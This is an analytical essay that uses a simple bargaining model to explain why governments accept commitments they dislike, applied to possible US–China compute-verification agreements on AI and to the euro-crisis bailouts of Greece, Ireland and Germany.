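# When governments accept binding AI commitments they would rather avoid

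## How pressure changes what a government will sign

Governments sometimes accept obligations they would rather avoid because refusing has become the worse option. On 5 July 2015 Greek voters rejected the terms of a bailout programme in a referendum, and eight days later their government accepted a harsher programme. Other governments have made similar decisions under economic pressure, military threat or technical dependence, on matters as different as banking supervision and nuclear inspection. Could something similar happen with artificial intelligence? The United States and China lead its development, and as of December 2026 both resist outside checks on that work and shared rules on the hardware it uses.

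That hardware, called compute, consists of the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the compute behind the most advanced models has doubled about every six months and grew 350 million times over in 13 years.

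Compute governance means rules that work through chips and data centres, such as registers, limits on training runs, licences and inspection. Ansari gives three reasons why regulators find compute easier to control than data or algorithms. Others can detect a large training run because it needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and anyone with access to the records can count the operations. The European Union's AI Act already puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators there still depend on the figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to confirm them.

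Confirming such figures requires verification, which means checking that a state is keeping its commitment by methods the other side trusts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides this into three tasks: locating compute, checking that known compute is not running a large training job, and establishing that the results of a model's safety tests are authentic. Without such checks, a state that limits its own AI may fall behind a rival that does not, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats fear of this as a main reason why agreements may fail.

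An export control bans the sale of certain goods abroad or requires a license for it. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) from the Dutch company ASML. An export control doesn't commit its target to anything, but it changes what the target stands to lose or gain in a later negotiation, because the government that imposed it can tighten it or offer to lift it.

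### What makes a commitment binding

A commitment is binding when it is hard to break, because it is law, because others monitor it, or because the state would lose something it needs. Statements after summits usually meet none of these conditions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but he described no inspections or penalties. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua used softer terms in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), where Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI risks and ensure that AI stays under human control.

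The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is at the other end. It has the United States and China lead a coalition that stops further progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The two would be the first members of a governing council, and each would make its own efforts to verify that the other complied. No government has signed it. Complying with a treaty like this would have downsides, so a government would sign it only if refusing had downsides too.

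### The worst deal a state will still accept

The worst deal that a party to a negotiation will accept depends on what happens if the talks fail. In *Analyzing Inter-State Negotiations in the Eurozone Crisis and Beyond*, Frieden and Walter (2018) call a government's valuation of that outcome its "reversion point". In most negotiations that outcome is the status quo, but in the eurozone crisis it was more often the breakup of the currency union or financial chaos, and debtor countries had the most to fear from either. Frieden and Walter use this to explain why the Greek vote, with 61% against the programme, gave the government no leverage. Greeks disliked the programme but disliked leaving the euro even more, and the other governments could see that the threat to refuse was a bluff.

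Five quantities turn this idea into a rough model:

- *b*, the inducement: what a state gains by signing, such as loans, market access, or the same limits on its rival.
- *d*, the cost of no agreement: the damage it expects if it refuses.
- *c*, the cost of the obligation: what it gives up by keeping the commitment.
- *s*, the exposure cost: the secrets and control it loses by letting others check.
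- *x*, the exit cost: the penalty it expects if it leaves after signing.

Signing leaves the state with b − c − s, and refusing leaves it with −d. It signs when the first is at least as good as the second, which rearranges to

b + d ≥ c + s.

This deliberate simplification treats a government as one person with one set of gains and losses, and it takes the terms of the deal as given.

The exposure cost is the least familiar of the five. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but the same information may help an enemy attack. They say Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

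An essay by Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses an AI test case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set size and to let monitors watch it. For each side, b is the warning it gets about the other's runs, and d is the damage from racing without that warning. The chance to surprise its rival, which it gives up under the agreement, is c, and s is what the monitors may learn about its chip stocks, bottlenecks or military projects. The units in this table are invented.

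| Situation | b + d | c + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 | refuses |
| Pressure raises d to 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 | refuses |
| Better verification cuts s to 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | refuses |
| Both changes together | 2 + 8 = 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 | signs |

Doubling what a state loses by refusing is not enough to make it sign if inspectors can still see too much. Cheap, discreet verification is not enough either if the state has little reason to want the deal. Daley likewise argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. An observer who saw only the second row, or only the third, might conclude that the pressure or the technology had no effect, but each brought the state closer to signing.

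Now suppose the pressure passes after signing and d falls back to 4. Staying is still worth 2 − 6 − 2 = −6, whereas leaving is worth −4 − x, so the state stays only if the exit cost x is at least 2. If the state received the whole inducement on the day it signed, it keeps those 2 units when it leaves, and x has to be at least 4. Lenders avoid this problem through conditionality, paying out help only as the borrower carries out listed measures and passes checks on them. Revealing secrets early has the opposite effect. A state cannot take back what inspectors have already seen, so the part of s it has already incurred gives it no reason to leave.

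An agreement between great powers has no lender or court behind it, so most of the penalty for leaving has to come from the other members. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an arrangement in which states build a verification device into many of their data-centre chips and use it to prove that they follow agreed norms. The device would not penalise violations, but a state that broke the rules would expect the others to retaliate, probably by ending their own compliance, which would put everyone in more danger. This prospect deters a state only as much as it fears an unrestrained rival, so a state confident of winning the race would have little to fear from leaving.

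The model has a weakness whatever units it uses, because nobody observes d directly. It is the damage in a world that did not happen, and Frieden and Walter themselves call for better ways to measure it. An analyst can easily reason in a circle, inferring a high d from a state's signature and then citing it to explain the signature. A historical case therefore counts as evidence only if something other than the signature shows what the government feared, such as bank withdrawals, internal memoranda, or a change in its offers when the threat grew.

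### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

A state can satisfy the inequality and still not sign, because it hopes for better terms. The standard treatment is *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998), which argues that states face two problems in sequence. They first have to choose one agreement among many, over which their interests conflict, and only then does the problem of cheating arise. Fearon was objecting to earlier theorists, who had mostly compared international cooperation to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if neither cheats. Cooperation survives in that game if the players care enough about future rounds, which theorists call a long "shadow of the future".

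Fearon's model joins the two. In the enforcement phase, each state compares the steady benefit of cooperating with a burst of gain from cheating, followed by a permanent breakdown. With total benefits from cooperation scaled to 1, a state with share z will keep the agreement if

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + k) / (a − z)].

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time the other side takes to detect cheating and respond, a is the gain from cheating before then, and k is the loss from having no cooperation. (Fearon writes k as c, and it corresponds to d above.) Patience and quick detection both make the condition easier to meet. In an invented example where a is 2, k is 1 and r is 10% a year, a state with half the benefits will keep the deal if it expects the other side to detect cheating and respond within 6.9 years. A state with only a fifth of the benefits needs to expect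 this within 5.1 years, but doubling its k raises the limit to 8.0 years. A state under pressure will therefore keep a bad deal even when cheating takes longer to detect, which in Fearon's terms makes it the less powerful one.

In the bargaining phase, each state holds out for whichever of two possible deals it prefers, while both suffer losses from having no agreement. Patience prolongs the delay, because terms that will last for decades are worth waiting for. If the better deal is worth 1 and the worse one 0, each state's losses from no agreement are 5, and the discount rate is 10%, the average wait in Fearon's slowest case is one year. His formula gives two years if the states are more patient, with a discount rate of 5%. Pressure also shortens the delay, since the wait falls to six months if the rate stays at 10% and both states' losses double.

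Fearon's main historical illustration is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not indefinitely match American military output, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but still preferred to wait. The evidence for Fearon's general claim is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer when negotiators can choose among many compromises, and that discount rates are hard to measure. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) found in an experiment that a higher chance of future rounds made outcomes worse, though through a related mechanism in which the players' bargaining strength shifts over time.

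Fearon also predicts that when governments think no deal would be enforceable, they may discuss how to make monitoring possible, make vague commitments for political purposes, or not bargain at all. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 looks like one of the first two. The Chinese statement on it was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

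### Which quantity each kind of pressure moves

Economic pressure mostly raises d, as when a creditor stops lending, a coalition imposes sanctions, or a supplier cuts off a chokepoint (a supply that few can provide and many need). How far d rises depends on asymmetric interdependence, where both sides need each other but one would suffer more from a break. The same pressure can raise b if whoever applies it offers to lift it. For example, a government can ban chip sales to raise d or promise to license them to raise b.

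The effect of a security threat is harder to predict. An arms race that a state expects to lose, or a danger that it shares with its rival, makes having no agreement worse (d). But the same fear can also make giving up a weapon worse (c), because the enemy looks more dangerous, and make inspections seem riskier (s), because inspectors look more like spies. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. France would not accept general arms limits without inspections, because it needed to be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted those inspections because it feared they would reveal how weak its own forces were. The limits that worked best covered large warships, which each navy could count through ordinary espionage.

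Technical limits can change three of the quantities. A state that cannot make a vital product at home has a higher d when its supplier threatens to cut it off. A state has a lower c when it could not build the banned technology anyway, because it gives up little by promising not to. Monitoring technology determines s. The Soviet Union refused American inspectors on its soil for most of the Cold War, but in the 1972 arms agreement it accepted verification by satellite, which did not require letting foreigners onto Soviet bases.

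The hope for AI is that chips could one day do the job of those satellites by proving how much computation a state had done without revealing what it was for. Daley doubts that s would fall as neatly as it does in the table, because AI systems that analyse monitoring data better would also infer more secrets from it. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely enough. Such devices could reach most of the world's AI chips while a few firms dominate advanced chipmaking, but that dominance may last no longer than the time needed. Pressure strong enough to raise d could therefore easily come and go before the means of lowering s exist.

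## Greece in 2015 accepts a programme its voters had rejected

Greek banks were closed when voters went to the polls on 5 July 2015, and the state of the banks was the main reason refusing a bailout had become so damaging. A bank lends out most of its deposits, often for years, but has to repay depositors whenever they ask. If it owes them €100 and keeps €5 in cash, it must borrow once they have withdrawn €5, even if all its loans are sound. In a country with its own currency, the central bank can always lend the money because it can create it. The Bank of Greece shares the euro with other central banks, so it cannot decide to do this alone.

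Euro-area banks normally borrow from central banks against collateral, meaning bonds or other assets with a good enough credit rating. A bank that has run out of such assets can ask its national central bank for emergency liquidity assistance, which the national central bank lends at its own risk and at a higher interest rate. The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees these loans. Its *What is a lender of last resort?* (2019) explains that only solvent banks qualify, and that two-thirds of the ECB's Governing Council can restrict the lending if they believe it interferes with monetary policy. According to *Greece*, the New Bagehot Project's case study of the Greek emergency loans, the council reviewed their total every two weeks.

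Greek banks were also exposed to their own government. They held a great deal of its debt, and it guaranteed their emergency loans. A default would have wiped out much of their collateral and left their solvency in doubt. Without new loans, the government would have had to keep the banks shut or pay people in a new currency, which meant leaving the euro. That prospect made up most of Greece's cost of no agreement, *d* in the model.

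### From the election to the closed banks

Alexis Tsipras and his radical-left party Syriza won the election of January 2015 after promising to undo austerity and seek a write-down of Greece's €320 billion public debt. The economy had shrunk by more than a quarter in five years. The new government inherited an unfinished bailout. The European Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), together called "the institutions", had to complete a review before Greece could receive the remaining €7.2 billion.

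On 4 February the ECB announced that it would stop accepting Greek government bonds as ordinary collateral from 11 February. It had been waiving its credit-rating rule for them, but explained in *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations* (2015) that it could no longer assume the programme review would succeed. Greek banks turned to emergency loans, which reached €66 billion that month and €87 billion in June as savers withdrew their money.

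The euro area's finance ministers, who meet as the Eurogroup, extended the programme on 20 February by up to four months. In the Eurogroup (2015) statement, Greece promised not to roll back earlier measures or make unilateral changes that would hurt the budget. It would receive nothing until the institutions had approved the finished review. In return, the institutions would take economic conditions in 2015 into account for that year's target for the primary surplus, the budget balance before interest payments. Finance minister Yanis Varoufakis called the wording on surpluses "constructive ambiguity", according to Agence Europe's *Agreement to extend Greek aid programme by four months*. In March, a European Council (2015) statement confirmed another small gain for Greece, that policy talks would take place in Brussels and the lenders' officials would come to Athens only to collect facts.

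Four months of talks failed to settle what the ambiguous wording meant. Early on 27 June Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' latest terms. The next day the ECB froze emergency lending to Greek banks at its existing level, as it announced in *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015). Savers were still withdrawing money, and the banks could not stay open without more emergency loans, so the government closed them and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 30 June the programme expired, and Greece missed a payment of about €1.6 billion to the IMF, which no advanced economy had done before.

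The No side won 61.3% of the valid votes on a turnout of 62.5%. On 6 July the ECB again refused to raise the ceiling and changed the discounts it applied to the banks' collateral. Three days later the government sent the lenders a new offer with lower pensions and higher value-added tax (VAT).

That offer is better evidence of what the government feared than its eventual signature. The government made it four days after voters rejected the programme, while the banks were still closed and about €3.5 billion was due to the ECB on 20 July. *Holding out for a better deal* (Pitsoulis and Schwuchow, 2015) reports that before the summit analysts put the chance of a chaotic exit from the euro at 50%. Tsipras later told his party's MPs in a closed session that leaving would have risked "an explosion of the state apparatus". His statement is weaker evidence than the timing of the offer, because by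 then he had a reversal to justify.

### Germany puts a euro exit on paper

The German finance ministry thought the offer too weak. Its paper of 10 July, *Comments on the latest Greek proposals* (2015), set out two options. Under the first, Greece would improve its offer with the full backing of its parliament, move €50 billion of state assets into a fund abroad, and accept automatic spending cuts whenever it missed its budget targets. Under the second, it would negotiate a "time-out" from the euro, which would allow a debt reduction that the ministry considered unlawful inside the currency union.

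It is unclear how seriously Berlin meant the second option. Körkemeier and Rinke's Reuters report, *Germany floats Greek euro "time-out" without more reforms*, cites coalition sources as saying that Chancellor Angela Merkel, her deputy, and finance minister Wolfgang Schäuble had discussed the paper's contents beforehand, and that they preferred Greece to reform and stay. An EU official dismissed a temporary exit as legally and economically unworkable. Even so, the finance ministers' draft for the summit contained the exit clause on the afternoon of 12 July, and according to Fortune's *The eurozone offered Greece a choice* (2015), Schäuble had insisted on it.

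Euro area leaders then negotiated for 17 hours. *The compromise with the Greek government* (2015), by Sven Giegold, a German Green member of the European Parliament, compares the terms from one text to the next.

| Issue | German paper, 10 July | Ministers' draft, 12 July | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | "Time-out" from the euro | "Time-out" from the euro | No mention of exit |
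| State assets | €50bn to a fund abroad | The same, as one of two options | Fund in Greece, run by Greek authorities under European supervision, with a €50bn target |
| Missed budget targets | Automatic spending cuts | Quasi-automatic cuts | Quasi-automatic cuts |
| Laws that broke the February deal | Not covered | Amend them or make up for them | The same, except for a law on humanitarian aid |

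Greece won some changes overnight, but leaders tightened other parts of the draft. They added a requirement that the institutions and the Eurogroup verify the first Greek laws, and they told Greece to modernise its rules on strikes and collective bargaining, where the draft had asked only for reviews. The exit clause made the consequences of refusing more concrete. It is hard to say how much of the final text resulted from the clause, since Greece had begun to give way before the German paper existed.

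### Laws first, money later

The lenders feared that a government signing under pressure would stop complying once the pressure eased. The Euro Summit statement (2015) therefore schedules most of Greece's concessions early and most of its rewards late.

Greece had to pass four sets of measures by 15 July, two days after the summit ended. They covered VAT, pensions, the independence of the statistics office, and the euro area's budget treaty, including its quasi-automatic spending cuts. A new code of civil procedure and EU rules on failing banks were due by 22 July. The lenders could decide to open talks on the detailed programme only after they had verified that parliament had passed the first four sets and endorsed every other commitment in the summit statement. Greece was legislating before it knew whether it would get a loan. Varoufakis, who had resigned after the referendum, called this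 "fiscal waterboarding" in his published annotations to the statement (Varoufakis, 2015).

This order fits the model. A government that has passed an unpopular pension law has already borne much of the political part of *c*, and leaving the programme would not undo that. Passing the laws also showed the lenders whether Tsipras could find a majority. Around 40 of his own MPs abstained or voted against the measures, and pro-European opposition parties supplied the missing votes.

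The statement also let the lenders intervene before a breach, whereas ordinary monitoring detects one afterwards. The government had to agree all draft laws in relevant areas with the institutions before showing them to the public or parliament. This made the exposure cost *s* unusually high, because Greece was giving up both information and control of its legislative agenda. The institutions' staff also returned to work in Athens, which reversed the March arrangement. If the budget fell short of its surplus target, the government would have to cut spending after consulting a Fiscal Council and getting the institutions' approval.

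Greece would transfer valuable state assets to a privatisation fund, which was meant to raise €50 billion over the life of the loan by selling them or earning money from them. Half would repay the money spent on rescuing banks, a quarter would reduce the debt, and a quarter would go to investment. This was one of the hardest parts of the programme to reverse, because a government cannot easily take back a company it has sold. But the leaders attached no penalty to missing the €50 billion target.

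Greece needed €82–86 billion in financing, including €10–25 billion for its banks. Lenders would hold €10 billion of the bank money in a separate account at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, so that the government could not spend it on anything else. They refused to reduce the face value of the debt and would consider longer repayment periods only after the first successful review. Euro area leaders said that the banks could not reopen without a rapid decision on the programme, and that the risks of delay remained "fully with Greece".

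The July agreement set stricter conditions at the start than the February agreement had. In February Greece could extend its programme for four months by making promises, and the only sanction was that it received no money. From July it had to enact measures before negotiations could begin. The banks reopened on 20 July with limits on withdrawals and transfers still in place. Parliament approved the detailed programme on 14 August, and Greece signed it on 19 August.

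### Whether resistance improved the terms

In *Puzzled out?*, Lim, Moutselos and McKenna reconstruct what Greece and Germany wanted at the start of the bailout talks of 2010, 2012 and 2015, and then compare it with what each got. Their method, process tracing, follows the steps between a supposed cause and an outcome to see whether the cause was really at work. They test three hypotheses:

- **Outside options.** The side that can better withstand having no agreement gets the larger share of the benefits.
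- **Tied hands.** A weak negotiator gets better terms by showing that voters or parliament at home would reject anything worse. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling.
- **Reverberation.** Negotiators can improve their terms by using threats or inducements to change opinion in the other country.

The record fits the first hypothesis best. Greek leaders faced default and a possible exit from the euro in all three rounds, while the danger to Germany fell over time. In 2010 Germany feared that a Greek default would spread to banks and other euro members, so it lent money it had not wanted to lend. By 2015 German banks had absorbed their losses on Greek bonds and the rest of the euro area was better protected, and that year's deal was the closest of the three to what Germany wanted. Comparing the three deals tests the hypothesis better than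 looking at any one of them, because the terms changed as Germany's potential losses from refusing shrank.

Domestic opposition did little to help Greece in its negotiations with creditors. Prime Minister George Papandreou announced a referendum on the second bailout in 2011, but Merkel and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, insisted that the vote be on whether Greece stayed in the euro. He cancelled it and resigned. In 2015 Greece held a referendum and voters rejected the creditors' terms, but the government then accepted a harsher programme. Lim and colleagues also find little sign of reverberation. When Greek ministers demanded war reparations from Germany, and when Varoufakis compared Greece to the Weimar Republic in front of a German audience, they mostly damaged relations with their creditors.

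Greece nevertheless made some gains, which Lim and colleagues trace to outside experts. In March 2011 the rating agency Moody's cut Greece's credit rating by three steps, and five days later European creditors lowered the interest on its loans by one percentage point and gave it longer to repay. After further downgrades in June, the creditors eased the terms again in July. By 2015 the rating agencies had lost this influence, and the IMF took over their role. The IMF's rules allow it to lend only to countries whose debt it considers sustainable, and it was saying publicly that Greece's debt was unsustainable. The German government needed the IMF in the programme to satisfy its own parliament. European creditors agreed to short-term debt relief in December 2016.

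The evidence for this last finding is only suggestive. The downgrades and the concessions may both have followed from bad economic figures that the creditors could see for themselves. In 2015 the IMF was also a lender threatening to leave, so the effect of its expertise is hard to separate from the effect of its leverage. Lim and colleagues rely on public sources and accept that their judgments about each side's opening position can be disputed.

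Pitsoulis and Schwuchow think that the Greek government bargained more cleverly than this. They argue that it deliberately prolonged the uncertainty, because every week with failing banks raised the risk of an accidental exit that the creditors also wanted to avoid. The referendum then gave it a reason to hold out for more. They cite press reports from December 2014 that put a third bailout at about €10 billion, whereas the eventual figure was as much as €86 billion. They also point to €35 billion of EU investment funds and surplus targets eased by some €20 billion.

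Much of this list is not evidence of what the referendum achieved. Greece had to repay the larger loan, and part of the increase covered damage to the economy and the banks during the standoff. The lenders had already offered in June to lower the surplus target to 1% for 2015, rising to 3.5% by 2018, and by the Commission's account that offer included the €35 billion. Pitsoulis and Schwuchow are more persuasive on the months before the vote, when the creditors did soften their position. Both sides made some concessions even at the summit. Donald Tusk, who chaired it, recalled that Greece and Germany were each ready to walk out over €2.5 billion because both felt they had conceded too much.

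### Ireland and the letter from Frankfurt

Ireland had faced the same kind of pressure in November 2010, when the ECB put its threat in writing. On Friday 19 November, ECB president Jean-Claude Trichet sent a secret letter to the Irish finance minister, Brian Lenihan. The ECB would allow emergency loans to Irish banks to continue only if Ireland committed in writing to seek a bailout, according to the BBC's *ECB publishes secret Irish bailout letters*. Trichet asked for a swift answer before markets opened the following week, according to the text printed by the Irish Times, *Jean Claude Trichet letter to Brian Lenihan*. Ireland reluctantly accepted €67.5 billion in rescue loans.

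When the ECB (2014) published the letter four years later, it said that domestic factors had pushed Ireland towards the programme. That is compatible with the letter also having played a part, because the banks' own troubles had made them dependent on emergency loans, and the letter gave the government a deadline. The letter is useful for the model because it records the threat directly, so nobody has to infer *d* from the fact that Ireland signed. No equivalent letter explains the Greek decision. The ECB's public statements from June and July 2015 describe a freeze under its existing rules, although the effect on the banks was much the same.

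### What governments could still decide, and what lasted

In *Bailed-out governments did not lose policy-making discretion during the Eurozone crisis*, Moury, Ladi and colleagues studied Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus between 2007 and 2019. They found that governments in this position kept some power over policy, although many observers had concluded that they lost all of it. The Greek government drafted its own reform of local administration, and Cyprus had a guaranteed minimum income and a national health system written into its programme. Portugal persuaded the lenders to drop a cut in the minimum wage. The Irish government, which had received Trichet's letter, kept changes to its corporate tax out of its programme, which mattered to it, although the lenders wanted them.

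Some governments passed reforms they had wanted anyway by presenting them as the lenders' demands. Ministers could do this because only a few people in the executive and the finance ministry knew what the lenders really insisted on. Lenders also overlooked measures that a government failed to carry out, especially late in a programme and, in Greece, once the lenders had grown tired of pressing for reform.

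Moury and colleagues also find that a government had more room when the lenders trusted it to share their assumptions and deliver what it had agreed. This helps explain why the 2015 terms were so intrusive, since six months of dealing with Tsipras had convinced the lenders that his government would do neither. The evidence qualifies the model but doesn't overturn it. A high *d* largely settled whether these governments signed, but they could still lower *c* by shaping the details beforehand or neglecting them afterwards.

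The Greek programme ended on 20 August 2018. Ministers were still amending the limits on withdrawals and transfers that May, according to the codified rules published by the Hellenic Bank Association, and Greek banks stopped using emergency loans only in March 2019. Tsipras's government used its new freedom to announce higher pensions and help for people on low incomes. Moury and colleagues found such reversals in all five countries, usually where they would win votes, but only a small share of the original reforms were undone in the first few years. Their study covers little more than one year after the Greek programme, which is too short to show how durable the Greek reforms were.

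Most reforms survived that year even though the lenders had paid out the loans and could no longer withhold the next instalment. One possible reason is that Greece had already been through much of the hardship caused by the tax and pension laws, and repealing them would have reopened a budget gap just as the country was trying to borrow from private investors again.

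## Germany in 2010–2012 accepts rescue funds and shared bank supervision

Germany had the strongest bargaining position of any government in the euro crisis, yet it too accepted commitments it had opposed. In February 2010 it would not promise Greece a loan. On 11 May its cabinet approved €123 billion in guarantees for a fund that could rescue any euro member. Two years later Germany agreed that the fund's successor could put money directly into other countries' banks, which it had also opposed. It then spent two years weakening that agreement.

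### From no loan to €123 billion

Under the no-bailout clause in the EU's treaties, neither the Union nor any member takes on another member's debts. Merkel held to it through the winter. Before the EU summit of 11 February she rejected a draft declaration by the euro area's finance ministers because she thought it came too close to promising a rescue, according to Schoeller's *Germany, the problem of leadership, and institution-building in EMU reform* (2018). In March she told the German parliament, the Bundestag, that rushing aid to Greece would be wrong and that the euro area needed a way to expel countries that kept breaking its rules.

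Euro area leaders promised loans on 25 March, but only as a last resort, at unsubsidised interest rates, with IMF participation and with every government's consent. On 11 April their finance ministers announced that Greece could borrow €30 billion from the other euro members and €15 billion from the IMF.

Greece asked for the money on 23 April, when investors were already demanding 8.8% a year to lend to it for ten years. Four days later the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Greek bonds to "junk", warned that investors could lose between half and three-quarters of their money in a default, and downgraded Portugal. It downgraded Spain the next day, and an Italian bond sale drew fewer buyers than expected. On 2 May the euro members and the IMF agreed to lend Greece €110 billion over three years. The Bundestag passed the German part on 7 May, and on 9 May EU finance ministers approved a €500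 billion rescue package for the euro area. Its main part was a company, the European Financial Stability Facility, that would sell bonds guaranteed by euro governments and lend the proceeds, with conditions, to members in trouble.

German banks' exposure to Greece gave the German government a direct interest in preventing a default. *The Domestic Politics of International Cooperation* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2017) puts that exposure at $44.2 billion in early 2010, second only to the French banks' $71.1 billion. One German bank, Hypo Real Estate, held $10.5 billion of Greek debt and already belonged to the German state after an earlier bailout. In *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*, Schimmelfennig concludes that if France and Germany had refused to rescue the debtor countries, they would have had to rescue their own banks.

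The banks' exposure cannot explain the timing, because they had the same problem in February, when Germany was still refusing. The new danger in late April was contagion, in which investors who had given up on Greece would stop lending to Portugal, Spain and Italy too. Schimmelfennig thinks the other euro members could probably have coped with a Greek default on its own, but Spain and Italy were too big to rescue. The Swiss bank UBS estimated in 2011 that leaving the euro would cost a strong country like Germany 20–25% of its annual output in the first year, against 40–50% for a weaker one. Because that estimate came a year later, better evidence of what Merkel believed in 2010 is that she pushed the law through two days before a state election in which she expected it to lose her party votes.

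### Playing chicken or waiting each other out

Schimmelfennig compares the euro crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The crash here was a breakup of the currency. Germany and its northern allies wanted the debtors to bear the cost of avoiding it through austerity, while the debtors wanted more help and softer terms. If the comparison holds, governments should hold out until a member is about to default and then compromise, no member should leave, and the side with less to fear from a breakup should get better terms. That is roughly what happened. The north paid for bailouts, and the south accepted the austerity attached to them.

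A late compromise is weak support on its own, so Schimmelfennig adds a comparison with the refugee crisis of 2015. European governments quarrelled just as bitterly over who should take in asylum seekers, and voters cared just as much. But the potential loss from failing to agree was small, with even pessimistic studies putting the cost of ending passport-free travel at no more than about 0.2% of output a year. Countries away from the migration routes refused to share the burden, and no permanent scheme followed. The comparison is useful because the estimates of *d*, the cost of no agreement, are not inferred from the outcome. It doesn't isolate the effect of *d*, though, because the euro area also had a powerful central bank, while the EU's border and asylum agencies were weak.

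Benczes (2017), in *Wait, see and hope*, argues that the Greek crisis of 2010 was a "war of attrition" rather than a game of chicken, because the Greek government did not threaten to default or leave the euro and did all it could to avoid both. This is the waiting game from Fearon's bargaining phase, in which neither side knows how much the delay is hurting the other. Each side keeps waiting while it expects the better terms from another week to outweigh its losses from the delay. A war of attrition should produce mounting losses, a long delay without open threats, and better terms for whichever side can wait longer. Benczes argues that Greece asked for help when the alternative had become a disorderly default, and that Germany agreed once the trouble had spread, by which time it had the strict conditions it wanted.

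Schneider and Slantchev accept that Germany was holding out for better terms in the early months, but not in April. By their account, Germany had won its demands, including a role for the IMF, in principle on 25 March and in practice on 11 April, yet it waited three more weeks. Greece did announce further cuts with the May deal, but they doubt that Germany had been waiting for those cuts. They also point out that Merkel had been telling Germans that Greece would need no bailout. If she had expected to approve a rescue and was bargaining over its terms, it would have made more sense to tell voters that one might be necessary and what Greece had to do to get it.

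### Voters who cannot tell how serious a crisis is

Many people at the time had a simpler explanation for the delay. North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, was to vote on 9 May, and a defeat there would cost Merkel's coalition its majority in the upper house of parliament. Schneider and Slantchev built a model to explain why voters would be fooled by such an obvious delay.

1. A crisis hits two countries. It is either mild or serious, and the governments know which, but the voters do not.
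2. Each government can pay for a rescue or do nothing. If both act, they split the cost. Voters want a rescue only if the crisis is serious, because a mild one does less damage than their share of the bill.
3. Some governments are keener on rescues than their voters. Schneider and Slantchev call them "internationalist" and assume that they feel only part of the cost. Voters know which kind of government they have.
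4. Voters see who acted and then vote. They reward a government for acting if they think the crisis is serious, and for doing nothing if they think it is mild.
5. After the election a mild crisis is over. A serious one has grown, everybody can see it, and whoever is in power has to pay for the rescue on top of the damage.

In an invented example, holding office is worth 10 units to a government, and a rescue costs 8, or 4 each if the two countries share it. A mild crisis does 3 units of damage and a serious one does 9. An internationalist government counts only a quarter of what it spends as a loss.

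Suppose first that voters rewarded any government that acted. In a mild crisis, an internationalist government that paid for the whole rescue alone would get 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 10 − 3 = 7 if it did nothing and kept office. It would therefore act even when there was no need, and its voters would learn nothing from seeing it act. A nationalist government, which feels the full cost, would get 10 − 8 = 2 by acting in a mild crisis and 7 by doing nothing. If it acts, its voters can conclude that the crisis is serious.

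Voters who initially think the crisis is mild will therefore punish an internationalist government for a rescue, even a necessary one. In a serious crisis, the government's payoff is −2 if it acts alone and loses office. If it waits and is still in office afterwards, its payoff is 10 − 9 − 1 = 0, so it waits. Its voters then lose 13 (9 in damage plus a rescue bill of 4), when an immediate shared rescue would have cost them only the 4. A secret agreement between the two governments to act together would fail, because each would win its election by doing nothing and leaving the other to pay.

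Waiting stops being worthwhile when the crisis gets bad enough. The government waits as long as

W ≤ V + t(C − K),

where W is the damage from a serious crisis left alone, V is the value of office, t is the fraction of the cost that the government feels, C is the cost of the whole rescue and K is its own share. With the numbers above the limit is 10 + ¼ × (8 − 4) = 11. If the expected damage jumps from 9 to 15, the government acts before the election and loses it.

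Schneider and Slantchev think this is what happened to Merkel. Other governments knew her as a keen European, and her voters saw no emergency. In a poll that March, 76% of Germans opposed helping Greece and 66% were confident their country could not suffer the same fate. Her ratings had slipped when rumours of a bailout began, and they recovered when she took a hard line. In late April a source close to the Spanish government, which then held the EU presidency, said the summit on Greek aid would take place on 10 May, the day after the state election. Then the downgrades made waiting too dangerous. Merkel made 15 appearances in the state to argue that the euro's stability was at stake, but 56% of Germans still thought the aid was wrong after it was agreed. Her party's vote share fell by 10.2 points, to its worst result ever in the state.

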